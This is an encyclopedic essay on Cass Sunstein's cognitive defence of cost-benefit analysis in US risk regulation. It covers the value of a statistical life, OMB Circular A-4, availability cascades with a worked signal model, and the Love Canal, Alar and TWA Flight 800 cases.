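# Cognitive arguments for and against cost-benefit analysis in risk regulation

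## Cost-benefit analysis and the cognitive case for it

Cost-benefit analysis judges a proposed rule or project by comparing what people would gain from it with what they would give up. Governments apply it to dams, roads and vaccination programmes. The United States also applies it to regulation, such as limits on pollutants, safety standards for cars and bans on dangerous chemicals. Economists usually defend the procedure as a way to prevent waste. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, offered a different defence, arguing that people misjudge risks in predictable ways and that the procedure corrects their mistakes. If he is right, even someone who cares little about efficiency has a reason to want the analysis done. His argument can support either more or less regulation, since misjudging a risk can lead a country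 to regulate too little or too much. The same concern now applies to regulating the most capable AI systems.

### The four steps

An analyst lists the effects of a proposed rule, quantifies them, converts them to money, and compares the totals. Suppose an agency is considering a limit on a solvent that factories use. The list would include the cost of new ventilation, the illnesses and deaths that the limit prevents, the higher price of the goods, and any danger from substitutes. In a simplified version with only two entries, the limit costs $300 million and prevents 40 deaths. The 40 deaths are an expected number, calculated by multiplying the 400,000 workers who breathe the solvent by the 1 in 10,000 reduction in each worker's risk of dying from it.

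The third step needs a price for those 40 deaths, and economists supply one with the value of a statistical life. This is the money people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, then

value of a statistical life = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

The "value of a statistical life" is the total that a group would pay to prevent one death among them on average. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, that value is $10 million. Economists infer the $100 from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, or from surveys. The name misleads many people because it sounds like the price of a particular person's life, and few people would sell theirs for $10 million.

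At $10 million each, the 40 deaths prevented are worth $400 million, and the solvent rule has a net benefit of $100 million. The fourth step is to choose the option with the highest net benefit, not just any option with a positive one. If a stricter limit would cost $500 million and prevent 50 deaths, its net benefit would be zero, so the milder limit is the better choice. The extra $200 million would prevent ten more deaths at $20 million each, twice what the workers would pay. The result also depends heavily on the value assigned to a statistical life. At $7 million, even the milder limit fails, because preventing 40 deaths is then worth only $280 million, less than the rule's $300 million cost.

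A person can accept some of these steps and reject others, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in a January 2026 rule on emissions from gas turbines. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), on the legal news site Mondaq, reports that the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for other techniques. The agency argued that the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than the science warranted, but it would still quantify the cut in emissions. The New York Times accused it of valuing human life at zero dollars. That is unfair to the agency's stated reasoning, though the worry behind it is sensible. People care about deaths and asthma attacks more directly than about tonnes of pollutant, and a reader who sees costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes has no obvious way to compare them.

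### The requirement in the United States

American agencies do cost-benefit analyses mainly because presidents have told them to. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 told agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to issue a major rule unless its benefits outweighed its costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in use and sets a softer test: the benefits must "justify" the costs. Agencies send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 "Open Banking" Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent OIRA a proposal on customers' bank data.

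OMB explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4. In *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*, OMB's then director, Bolten (2003), presented it to department heads as guidance on what the 1993 order requires. The circular covers "economically significant" rules, which OIRA's administrator, Graham, described in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* as generally those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more.

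OMB has changed the circular twice since then. It issued a revised version in November 2023, which applied from March 2024. As *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records, the revision set a default rate of 2% for discounting future effects and recommended distributional weighting, which lets analysts count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered OMB to revoke that version and bring back the old one (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so on 12 February. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, has no later replacement, so the 2003 version appears to be in force.

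These changes left the basic instruction in place. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) directs agencies to assess costs and benefits, including effects that are hard to measure, and to consider not regulating. Agencies should then choose the approach with the largest net benefit "unless a statute requires otherwise". Some statutes do, such as the Clean Air Act, which directs EPA to set air pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health. For those rules, the analysis informs the public and the White House but does not determine the standard.

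### From efficiency to cognition

Economists who defend cost-benefit analysis call a rule efficient if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Net benefit in money is a test for this. The defence has well-known weaknesses. The winners do not have to compensate anyone. Rich people can pay more for safety than poor people can, so a measure based on willingness to pay gives more weight to rich people's safety. Many people also think a government has aims besides efficiency, such as fairness.

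Sunstein did not try to win that argument. He held that cost-benefit analysis is "most plausibly justified on cognitive grounds", as a remedy for bad thinking about risk by individuals and by whole societies. His case is easier to test with its premises laid out separately:

1. People make predictable errors about risk.
2. The errors reach regulation, because the public demands rules and officials respond.
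3. Cost-benefit analysis corrects the errors.
4. It corrects them better than the feasible alternatives would, and without adding worse errors of its own.

The first three premises can all be true and the conclusion still false, because they establish only that cost-benefit analysis does some good. A government deciding whether to require it also needs to know that this good is worth the time and staff, that no cheaper method would do as much, and that the analysis does not do more harm than good. Only the fourth premise establishes this, and even solid research on how ordinary people misjudge risk does not support that premise.

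For the first premise, Sunstein lists six sources of error. The last column of the table shows what an analysis would have to contain to correct each one.

| Error | What goes wrong | What the analysis would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People think a hazard likely because examples come easily to mind | Recorded or estimated frequencies |
| Cascades | People adopt or profess a belief because others seem to hold it | An estimate drawn from the evidence itself |
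| Unseen benefits | People see the danger of an activity and overlook what they gain from it | An entry for the benefits of the activity |
| Unseen side effects | People overlook the risks and costs that a rule sets off elsewhere | A list that follows the rule's effects outward |
| Alarm | Strong emotion fixes attention on the worst outcome and away from its likelihood | The probability of the harm as well as its size |
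| Isolation | People judge one problem at a time, with nothing beside it | A common scale for different problems |

### Availability, alarm and isolation

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in the 1970s. In one of their demonstrations, people tend to think that a page of text contains more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-last letter. This is impossible, because every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. People make the mistake because "ing" words are easier to think of. Vividness and recency have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's estimate of the risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper.

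Much of the evidence on real hazards comes from another psychologist, Paul Slovic, whose work Sunstein reviewed at length in *The Laws of Fear* (2001). In one study, researchers told people how many Americans died each year in motor vehicle accidents, about 50,000 at the time, and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. (Without a starting figure, people have little idea even of the right order of magnitude.) They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism, homicide and cancer, which all get a lot of publicity, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma, emphysema and diabetes, which kill people one at a time and which many people live with for years. They also believed that homicide killed more people than suicide, when it killed fewer. People's decisions about insurance show the same pattern. Those on flood plains are much less likely to buy it if there has been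 no recent flood, and the share of people with earthquake cover jumps after an earthquake, then steadily declines as the memory fades.

Sunstein does not call this irrational. People with little information can reasonably rely on recent events, and insurance costs money. But he argues that this sensible shortcut still produces false beliefs, and that the errors run in a predictable direction. The studies of causes of death support him on that point. They are weaker evidence about policy, because estimating forty death tolls for a researcher is very different from deciding which hazards deserve public money.

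Alarm can distort people's decisions even when they know the odds. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes the tendency, when emotions run high, to focus on a bad outcome and lose sight of how likely it is. In Sunstein's example, a person might pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but the choice is coherent if the person dislikes risk. If the same person would also pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $900, where the expected loss is under a cent, they are no longer taking probability into account. Sunstein draws on experiments in which differences in probability mattered much less when the outcome stirred strong feeling. He thinks this helps explain why Americans who admitted that the statistical risk was tiny still refused to fly after a crash. Large differences in probability usually still matter, he says,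 and they matter more when people can see what they give up by being cautious. For example, one unpublished study found that frequent flyers were willing to spend less money and waiting time on extra airport security. He also thinks focusing on the worst case may be reasonable when nobody can assign a probability at all.

Isolation gets less attention in the literature than the other two, though it may be the easiest of the six to correct. A person who hears only about a leaking waste dump has no reason to call it a minor problem, but might well rank it low after seeing it in a list of hazards with the expected deaths from each. In the late 1980s, EPA compared its own experts' rankings with the public's. Four of the public's top five health concerns were toxic waste dumps, factory pollution in rivers and lakes, and two nuclear hazards: radioactive waste and accidents that release radiation.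 The experts rated none of these as "high" and left the two nuclear items off their ranking. The public put indoor air pollution and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, at the bottom, while the experts rated both as high.

### From public error to public policy

The EPA comparison is also Sunstein's best evidence for the second premise. EPA observed, with some discomfort, that its policies and budget followed the public's list rather than its experts' list, as one would expect if public fear drives regulation. Sunstein argues that officials in a democracy react to public alarm, so worry about plane crashes should lead to aggressive regulation of airlines, and worry about waste dumps should lead to heavy spending on clean-up.

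But a budget can match public worry for other reasons. Sunstein himself grants that interest groups play a large part, both directly and by stirring up or calming public concern. The gap between the two lists also doesn't prove that the public had its facts wrong. Slovic attributes such gaps partly to a difference in values, since ordinary people care about features of a risk that a death count leaves out. If he is right about some of these gaps, some of what looks like error is disagreement about values. The second premise is plausible as a tendency, but it is much harder to say how much of any given rule it explains.

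Sunstein adds that officials use the availability heuristic too. This strengthens the second premise, because errors can then enter policy through officials as well as voters. But it raises a problem for the third premise, because officials also carry out the analysis.

Some steps of the analysis correct the six errors better than others. Listing the effects reveals those people would otherwise miss, and quantifying them supplies the frequencies and probabilities that people neglect because of availability and alarm. It is less clear what the third step, pricing the effects, adds. Money helps with isolation because it provides a common scale, but an agency can compare rules without deciding what a life is worth. It can divide the cost of the solvent rule by the deaths it prevents, get $7.5 million per death, and compare that with the same figure for a rule on radon. The cognitive argument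 therefore supports the first two steps more strongly than it supports pricing, and someone who objects to putting a price on lives could accept most of it.

### The fourth premise

American courts have long had an alternative to cost-benefit analysis. In 1980, in a case about benzene in the workplace, the leading opinion in the Supreme Court held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had to show a "significant" risk before it could regulate, and the justices measured significance by probability. Sunstein reads decisions like this one as an early legal answer to probability neglect. The test demands fairly little of an agency, which has to estimate how likely the harm is but does not have to put a monetary value on effects or add them up. It would do little about unseen side effects, and nothing about a serious hazard that no agency has proposed to regulate. Still, it directly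 addresses probability neglect, the error Sunstein treats as most dangerous in moments of public fear. Other alternatives to cost-benefit analysis include better public information and giving more decisions to expert bodies that are somewhat removed from politics.

The other half of the premise concerns errors that the procedure might add. EPA said it dropped its dollar figures in 2026 because they made uncertain estimates look firm, which would be one such error. People can also overlook effects that are hard to quantify when other effects are given as numbers, even though OMB tells agencies to describe the unquantified ones. And Sunstein concedes that experts can have their own biases and agendas. These concerns don't show that the procedure does more harm than good, but judging whether it does requires evidence about analysts at work. Experiments on the procedure itself are far more direct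 evidence than studies of lay people guessing death tolls.

### Rules that the analysis prompted

Many environmentalists have seen cost-benefit analysis as a way to block regulation, and Reagan's order did little to change their minds. Sunstein disagrees, and his disagreement follows from his own premises. If people overestimate vivid hazards and underestimate dull ones, careful analysis should reveal neglected dangers as well as exaggerated ones. He gives two cases in which he thinks it revealed a neglected danger.

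The first case is leaded petrol. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and lead from exhaust fumes harms children's brains. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration was considering looser limits. EPA's economists compared the refiners' extra costs with the savings on car maintenance and on medical care and special schooling for children with high blood lead levels. The benefits were several times the costs, and in 1985 the agency cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90%. The second case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, which damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefit of preventing deaths from skin cancer far outweighed the cost of controls. The United States later backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987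 treaty that limited the gases.

Both cases are evidence against the idea that cost-benefit analysis only blocks rules, especially since the administration was hostile to regulation. But the analysis did not act alone in either case. Lead in petrol was already falling because new cars had catalytic converters that lead would ruin, and in 1985 British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the hazard vivid. Researchers could also quantify the harm in both cases, using lead levels in children's blood and projected cancers. Without such data, an analyst would find it much harder to make the case for regulating a neglected danger.

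### Agreement without shared foundations

Sunstein also hoped that the cognitive case would help build political agreement on cost-benefit analysis among people who disagree about the deepest reasons for it. He calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". An economist can support the analysis because it promotes efficiency, while someone who thinks efficiency is overrated can support it because voters and officials ought to know what a rule will do before they choose it. Neither has to accept that willingness to pay should settle every public question, and Sunstein leaves room for distributional weights and other fairness considerations.

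It is a reasonable hope for the first two steps, since hardly anyone wants to regulate without knowing the effects. It is less reasonable for the fourth. Leiserson, in *Reforming regulation*, accepts the procedure as a useful guide for many environmental rules but wants to stop requiring it for tax rules and for benefit programmes such as Social Security. The standard method counts a payment from one person to another as a gain and an equal loss, which cancel out. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a form of tax avoidance by large partnerships, and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to undo one part of the package, the only economic effect its analysis reported was a saving of $163 million in compliance costs for businesses. The analysis left out the tax revenue because it was a transfer. Someone who thinks the measure's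 whole purpose was to raise revenue has no reason to judge it by that total. Rules that work through transfers made up roughly half of those that OIRA reviewed between 2002 and 2023.

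## Availability cascades

Most of the errors on Sunstein's list can happen to a person alone, but in a cascade the error spreads from one person to the next. Cascades therefore matter to the second premise, that errors reach regulation. If people misjudged a hazard independently, some would worry too much and others too little, and many of their mistakes would cancel out before they reached a legislature. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) tried to explain why millions of people sometimes make the same mistake at once, and why governments then act on it. Timur Kuran, an economist, had earlier studied how people hide their real opinions under social pressure.

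### From an event to a law

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. The trigger is usually a striking event, such as a chemical leak. Because of the availability heuristic, people who hear of the leak judge such leaks to be more likely. The cascade starts when some people's fear gives others a reason to be afraid. If a million people see the same plane crash on the news and each independently becomes afraid of flying, that is not a cascade, because nobody has influenced anybody else.

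It can do so in two ways. One is an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a hazard treat other people's alarm as evidence. In one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would otherwise have dismissed the idea as silly, but takes it seriously because two people already believe it. By the time Entin hears about the dump, all his friends are worried, and he assumes they can't all be wrong.

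In a reputational cascade, people profess a belief to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. An official who considers a spill harmless may still call for action so that nobody can accuse her of being weak on the environment. Kuran and Sunstein cite an experiment on this kind of pressure by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several confederates had given the same wrong answer. About a third of the answers were wrong, although the right one was obvious. Far fewer were wrong when a single confederate disagreed with the others.

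The two processes strengthen each other. People who hear the official's speech can't tell that she is insincere, so they count it as further evidence of danger. Meanwhile, as doubters go quiet, a resident who has doubts finds fewer neighbours who share them and fewer sceptical newspaper articles, and begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Politicians then face a demand for action that looks almost unanimous. The resulting law can outlast the evidence for it, because anyone who questions it meets with disapproval and has little chance of changing anything alone.

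Availability cascades can occur even when people are reasonable. Kuran and Sunstein point out that it is reasonable to learn from others when you know little yourself, and to care what others think of you. A cascade requires people to differ in how easily evidence or pressure moves them, because if everyone had the same threshold, they would all change their minds together.

### A worked model

Economists published the first formal models of informational cascades in 1992, and Kuran and Sunstein drew on them without working through one. In a simple version, a waste dump is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each resident has one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is right with probability 2/3. The residents announce their opinions in turn, hearing the earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

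The first resident has only her own signal, so she announces it. If the second resident's signal matches her opinion, he repeats that opinion. If it differs, the two signals cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, the first two opinions reveal the first two signals.

Now suppose both said "dangerous". The third resident has heard two signals for danger, so even if her own signal indicates safety, the evidence favors danger two to one. She says "dangerous" whatever her signal is, so the fourth resident learns nothing new from her opinion. The fourth and all later residents are therefore in the same position as the third. If the first two residents had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled and the third would have relied on her own.

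Each pair of residents therefore has a (2/3)² = 4/9 chance of starting a correct cascade and a (1/3)² = 1/9 chance of starting a wrong one. The remaining 4/9 of the time they disagree and the process begins again. Since one cascade or the other eventually starts,

probability that everyone settles on the wrong belief = (1/3)² ÷ [(2/3)² + (1/3)²] = 1/5, or 20%.

A resident who relied only on her own signal would be wrong 33% of the time, so the cascade does better than one person alone. But the residents could do far better by pooling their signals. If 101 of them each voted according to their own signal, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. In a cascade, all the signals after it begins go unused, so a town of any size is only about as accurate as a majority vote among five people, which would be wrong 21% of the time.

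Someone who learns that a belief spread by cascade should not treat more believers as stronger evidence, since the thousandth believer adds none. But they have no reason to conclude that the belief is false, because in this model it is true four times out of five.

That result depends on the signals being better than chance. Suppose a frightening news story misleads people, so that their signals are right only 40% of the time, but they still trust those signals. The chance of a wrong cascade is then 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, whereas one person judging alone would be wrong 60% of the time. A cascade therefore increases the chance of error when signals are usually wrong, instead of reducing it as it does when they are usually right. This is why the availability heuristic matters so much to Kuran and Sunstein's account.

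Social pressure also makes the group less accurate in the model. If the second resident always repeats the first's opinion to avoid giving offence, and nobody else knows this, the third will count one signal as two. Everyone then follows the first speaker, and the group is wrong 33% of the time, no better than one person alone.

A purely informational cascade should also be easy to break. It rests on two signals, so one published test, even if no more reliable than one resident's evidence, would be enough to make the next resident's own signal matter again. Kuran and Sunstein agree that such beliefs are fragile, so they have to explain scares that survive years of contrary evidence by reputational pressure or by the public's distrust of whoever publishes the test.

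### Entrepreneurs and local cascades

Cascades often involve "availability entrepreneurs", Kuran and Sunstein's name for people who try to start or prolong cascades by publicising selected incidents and tying them to disasters that people remember. They can work in government, business, the press or charities. Companies that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicise the most extravagant damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein think that many entrepreneurs, perhaps most, more or less believe their own warnings, partly because their friends do too.

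They also accept that a misleading campaign can do good. American news outlets often falsely report that suicides rise at Christmas. One source of the story is suicide hotlines, which raise money at that time of year. The publicity may prompt some suicides, but the hotlines may prevent more with the money they raise.

Many cascades stay within one region, social group or circle of activists, because people discount what outsiders tell them. Kuran and Sunstein call these local cascades. One group may become convinced that global warming is a fraud, and another that every pesticide is a grave danger. Countries can also settle on different beliefs about the same facts. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of nuclear power, which the French widely accepted and many Americans feared. The concept may be too flexible, since a cascade could explain almost any difference of opinion. It is more convincing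 when there is evidence of how the belief spread, which Kuran and Sunstein try to provide in their three main cases.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with soil and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were then built. After years of heavy rain the canal overflowed in 1976, and the local newspaper began to report children with burns, foul smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, but in early 1978 the EPA said the levels were not threatening.

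Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read the stories and went door to door organising protests. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, she became the leading availability entrepreneur. In August 1978 New York's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave, which made other residents ask why their own health mattered less. The governor, who was in a close election, agreed to move 239 families. One later study reported high rates of miscarriage, and another reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. The second study leaked to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which committed $1.6 billion over five years to cleaning up waste sites. By 1994 the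 total had reached $13.6 billion.

Kuran and Sunstein regard most of this as a costly mistake. They report that other scientists discredited both alarming studies, that the state health department's follow-up found no abnormal health trends, and that EPA found "no evidence of environmental contamination" after taking 6,000 samples in 1982. They argue that the money would have saved far more lives if the government had spent it on discouraging smoking or improving diets.

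The scientific record on Love Canal is less reassuring than Kuran and Sunstein suggest. EPA's all-clear applied to the wider neighbourhood, and the agency did find contamination in some of the houses closest to the canal. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the data could not show whether the area was safe to live in. The state health department later traced about 6,000 former residents and found no overall excess of cancer, but more of the babies born at Love Canal before the evacuation were premature than expected. Kuran and Sunstein also took much of their evidence second-hand, from a book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and a report by the American Council on Science and Health, a group with industry funding. Love Canal still fits their account of how alarm spread, and the national response may well have been out of proportion, but the evidence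 does not clearly show that the alarm was baseless.

Their evidence for reputational pressure is also thinner than their evidence for the spread of fear. They report that people who questioned the danger were accused of helping a cover-up, and they say officials "plainly" misrepresented their own views. But they have no survey comparing what officials or residents said in public with what they thought in private.

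### Alar

Growers sprayed apples with a chemical called Alar to keep them on the tree longer. About 1% of Alar was UDMH, which had caused tumours in rodents at high doses. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used preliminary test results to estimate that about 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. NRDC had planned for people to hear the message so often, from so many outlets, that the story would keep spreading without its help. One caller to a poison-control centre asked whether it was safe to pour apple juice down the drain, and schools stopped serving apples.

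EPA estimated the risk at 1 in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market. EPA later lowered its estimate to 1 in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that the withdrawal might not have passed "any form of cost-benefit analysis", especially if higher apple prices led children to eat less fruit.

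That conclusion is doubtful, because most of the losses came from the panic, not from growing apples without Alar. Suppose a ban without panic had cost $100 million and 20 million children were exposed, roughly the number NRDC's figures imply.

| Source of the estimate | Risk per exposed child | Cancers prevented | Cost per cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC | 1 in 4,200 | about 4,800 | about $21,000 |
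| EPA, 1989 | 1 in 111,000 | about 180 | about $560,000 |
| EPA, later | 1 in 250,000 | 80 | $1.25 million |
| United Nations panel | none | 0 | no benefit |

On either of EPA's estimates, a ban at that price would look reasonable to someone who values preventing a death at $10 million, but on the panel's view it would waste money. The science was also less one-sided than the usual account suggests. EPA had proposed banning Alar in 1985, four years before the broadcast, though its scientific advisers thought the evidence too weak. Kuran and Sunstein note in a footnote that two public health scientists, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, still defended the case against Alar in 1998. When apple growers sued the broadcaster, CBS, the court ruled against them because they could not prove the programme's statements false. If EPA was right, the risk was real but NRDC exaggerated it by a factor of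 60.

### TWA Flight 800

In July 1996 a TWA airliner exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed new security measures within 45 days of its creation, and President Clinton approved most of them within another month. Kuran and Sunstein report an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year, and a total cost that may have exceeded $6 billion. They believe officials privately doubted that terrorists were responsible but did not want to seem callous by saying so. They also argue that the measures could have caused deaths, because more expensive and slower flights encourage people to drive, which is much more dangerous.

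When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, investigators had not established the cause of the crash. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. They were right that the evidence did not support the terrorism theory. But the crash exposed a neglected hazard, and in 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered changes to make fuel tanks less flammable. The attacks of September 2001 also make it harder to dismiss airline terrorism as imaginary, although the 1996 measures dealt mainly with bombs. The public had reason to demand safer planes after the crash, but the first response addressed the wrong cause.

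### How often the alarm is false

Kuran and Sunstein chose these cases because they illustrated the theory well, and said that their argument didn't depend on them. They joked that they were exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic. Three vivid stories can show that harmful cascades are possible, but not how common they are.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) responded to critics who complained of "environmental hoaxes" and "eco-myths", phrases highlighted in a review on the website Irish Environment. They searched the literature and asked specialists in regulation for cases that other people had called false alarms, and found 88. They then checked whether a government had regulated a hazard that later evidence showed to be harmless or minor.

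They counted only four false alarms. One was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The others involved the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize. In many of the remaining cases, the hazard had turned out to be real or the science was still unsettled. In others, no government had acted, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or regulation had replaced one risk with another.

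The result weakens arguments that rely on long lists of environmental scares, but it does not establish that only 4 in 88 regulations are mistaken, because the 88 cases are a collection of accusations rather than a random sample of rules. The count is also low partly because the researchers did not classify cases with unsettled science as false alarms. A scare can do great harm without any regulation, as the Alar scare did when shoppers stopped buying apples. A hazard can also be real while the response costs far too much, which is Kuran and Sunstein's main complaint about Love Canal. The agency that published the count had a point of view as well, since its project was meant to show how costly the misuse or neglect of precaution can be.

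Other evidence suggests that public concern is usually more sensible than the famous scares imply. Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, cites research by George Loewenstein and Jane Mather which found that American concern about a risk usually rises and falls with the risk. The exceptions were panics, such as sudden leaps in worry about teenage suicide and herpes in the 1970s and 1980s, which followed vivid cases or heavily reported findings. Sunstein also describes a study of rural Kenya and Malawi, where HIV was a real danger and fear of it spread socially, as the theory predicts. People there became much more worried about infection if at least one person in their social circle was very worried.

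### Cascades that suppress concern

The same process can hide a danger. If early reports describe a leak as trivial, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, so people with evidence of harm keep it to themselves. Everyone else then takes the silence as a sign of safety. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of a university campus where students treat women who report rape as promiscuous or as complainers. Fewer women then report it, so the campus seems safer than it is, which makes the next woman less likely to be believed or to come forward.

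Second-hand smoke shows how such a silence can end. Kuran and Sunstein recall that in the 1970s few people thought it harmful, and a person who asked a smoker to move risked an angry reply. By the late 1990s smokers risked disapproval if they called it harmless. Opinion had changed faster than the evidence had accumulated, and Kuran and Sunstein thought many Americans had come to exaggerate the risk. But the cascade had moved opinion in the right direction, since in 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease in non-smoking adults.

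Availability entrepreneurs are valuable in these cases, because one person acting alone can rarely change what others dare to say. Their task is harder when a danger lies far in the future. Sunstein argues that most people cannot easily picture the harms of climate change, so they may not recognize those harms until it is too late to prevent them. He expected the United States to act more strongly only if incidents such as hurricanes seemed to connect climate change with serious damage. A safeguard that only calms people would therefore reduce excessive fear but not the neglect of real dangers, which it might make worse.

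### The proposed safeguards

Kuran and Sunstein want a government that can resist false alarms and notice dangers that nobody is talking about. They propose cost-benefit analysis as a check on rushed laws and cite an earlier case in which it worked. When the government considered making young children use their own safety seats on planes, an analysis found that the rule would lead to more deaths, because some families would drive instead of paying for an extra seat. That finding helped defeat the proposal.

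Kuran and Sunstein also want outside scientists to review the evidence behind new rules, and a public website that gives the best estimate of each risk in plain language, with more technical detail for those who want it. The website would show where scientists disagree. It would also publish anonymous polls beside ordinary ones, so that people could see whether others privately shared their doubts. They would prefer a body outside government to run the website, because the public might trust it more.

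Other proposals would protect officials from sudden public pressure. A new committee in Congress would rank risks and have some power over spending, and the White House's regulatory office would gain authority to set priorities as well as review costs. Kuran and Sunstein are cautiously sympathetic to laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products, but they admit such laws could discourage people from reporting real hazards.

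Kuran and Sunstein's own cases raise a difficulty for the proposals that rely on better information. At Love Canal, EPA said in 1978 that the contamination was not threatening, and in 1980 an expert panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness. Neither had much effect. The local health department gave residents its study results without explaining what the numbers meant, and one mother began to cry when she saw them. EPA's lower estimate for Alar came after shoppers had stopped buying apples. Kuran and Sunstein reply that earlier review and wider publicity might have contained both scares. This is plausible for Alar, where the panic grew out of a single number, but less so for Love Canal, where residents did not trust the people trying to reassure them.

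Insulating officials does not depend on persuading the public, so it might work where information fails. But it carries a greater risk, because officials who can ignore a mistaken public can also ignore one that has noticed a real danger before they have.

### Analysts inside the cascade

All these safeguards assume that someone can assess the evidence without being influenced by the cascade, but in Kuran and Sunstein's own examples, the experts often were influenced. The state's health commissioner called Love Canal a "great and imminent peril", and scientists produced the studies of miscarriages and chromosomes that deepened the panic. After EPA published its lower estimate for Alar, it announced that it would seek changes to make suspected carcinogens easier to ban, which Kuran and Sunstein describe as joining "the alarmist bandwagon".

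Cost-benefit analysis offers limited protection against availability cascades, because its result depends on the risk estimate the analyst starts with. An analyst who accepted NRDC's figure for Alar would have found that the benefits of a ban far exceeded its costs, even with correct arithmetic. Analysts can also be caught in a local cascade within their profession, in which colleagues share assumptions and penalise anyone who questions them. Such a cascade could as easily lead them to dismiss a real danger as to exaggerate a small one.

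Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge much of this in a footnote. They see advantages in letting reviewers stay anonymous, because scientists may hesitate to challenge a popular claim under their own names. They add that anonymity would not guarantee objectivity, and that experts can be more overconfident than lay people when a subject is hard to predict. Anonymity would also prevent a public that already suspects a cover-up from checking who the reviewers are or who pays them.

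The worked model suggests that an analyst who forms her opinion from what everyone else is saying adds nothing, like the residents who repeat the first two. To be useful, she would have to collect evidence that the crowd has not used, as EPA did when it took thousands of samples at Love Canal, and publish it along with her conclusion. She is more likely to do this if her agency must show its data and assumptions, but not if it must report only a net benefit.

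## Social amplification and attenuation of risk

Kuran and Sunstein explained how alarm about a hazard spreads and becomes law. Eleven years earlier, in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) had proposed a broader framework to explain why some accidents that hurt almost nobody do great social and economic damage, while some hazards that kill thousands of people a year attract little attention. They also complained that cost-benefit analysts usually count only direct harm, such as deaths, injuries and damaged property, and so miss much of the harm that some accidents do.

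### From signal to ripple

The process starts with an event, such as a leak or a report of pollution. People learn about it through signals such as a news story, an official statement or a neighbour's remark. Signals pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations: scientists, government agencies, the news media, activist groups, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station passes on only part of the message and often adds something. For example, a scientist might report how much of a chemical a factory emits each day, an agency might add that the amount is over the legal limit, and a campaigner might add that big business is poisoning the town. The message becomes more alarming at each step, even though nobody has lied.

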